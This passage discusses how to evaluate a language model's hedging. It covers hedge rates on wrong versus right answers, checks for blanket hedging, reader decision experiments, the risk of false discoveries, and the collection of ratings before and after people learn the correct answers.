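This model slightly overstates its confidence in both groups, and its hedges separate them well. The same table shows that it hedged 160 of its 310 wrong answers (52%) and 240 of its 1,590 right ones (15%). A model that hedged at random would hedge both at the same rate. By comparison, the figures in *Wrong with Confidence* imply that its models hedged about 25% of wrong answers and 11% of right ones.

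A model can hedge much more often on wrong answers than on right ones and still do some blanket hedging, so the developer should separately check about 200 questions that the model always gets right. The model should hedge on almost none of them. If an update raises the hedge rate on wrong answers from 52% to 70% but also makes the model hedge when it says Paris is the capital of France, its hedges have become less useful to the reader.

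The developer can test how readers use the hedges by showing them the answers in one of three versions: with the model's own hedges, with no hedges, or with the same number of hedges attached to answers at random. Readers can accept each answer or spend time checking it, and they earn money for accepting right answers and lose money for accepting wrong ones. If the model's own hedges lead to no better decisions than the random ones, they have only made readers more cautious. Detecting an improvement from 60% to 65% good decisions would take roughly 1,500 independent decisions per version.

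The developer should choose these comparisons in advance, because anyone who searches the results for subjects in which the model hedges strangely will find some by chance, about five in every hundred at the usual significance threshold. A striking example of a confident mistake is worth investigating, but it isn't evidence of a trend. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI systems search for patterns in other models' behaviour and found that between 40% and 95% of the reported patterns weren't real. Retesting each candidate pattern on new prompts, with a stricter statistical standard, reduced this to about 10%, their target, but also discarded about a third of the real discoveries.

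Finally, the developer should collect ratings twice, once before people learn the correct answer and once after. People should score each answer from 1 to 5 instead of choosing between two versions, because a choice doesn't record how much worse a confident mistake is than a hedged one. Suppose that on questions where the model is 70% sure, people at first give plain answers 4.2 and hedged answers 3.8. After they learn the truth, the scores might be:

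| Version | When right | When wrong | Average at 70% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3.60 |
| Hedged | 4.1 | 2.8 | 3.71 |

Here people still prefer the plain version in seven cases out of ten, but the hedged version has the higher average rating. A developer that trained on the first ratings would therefore give people answers they liked less once they knew the facts. If people instead still rated plain answers higher on average after seeing how many were wrong, the developer would have much better evidence than it has now that users want directness at that level of confidence.
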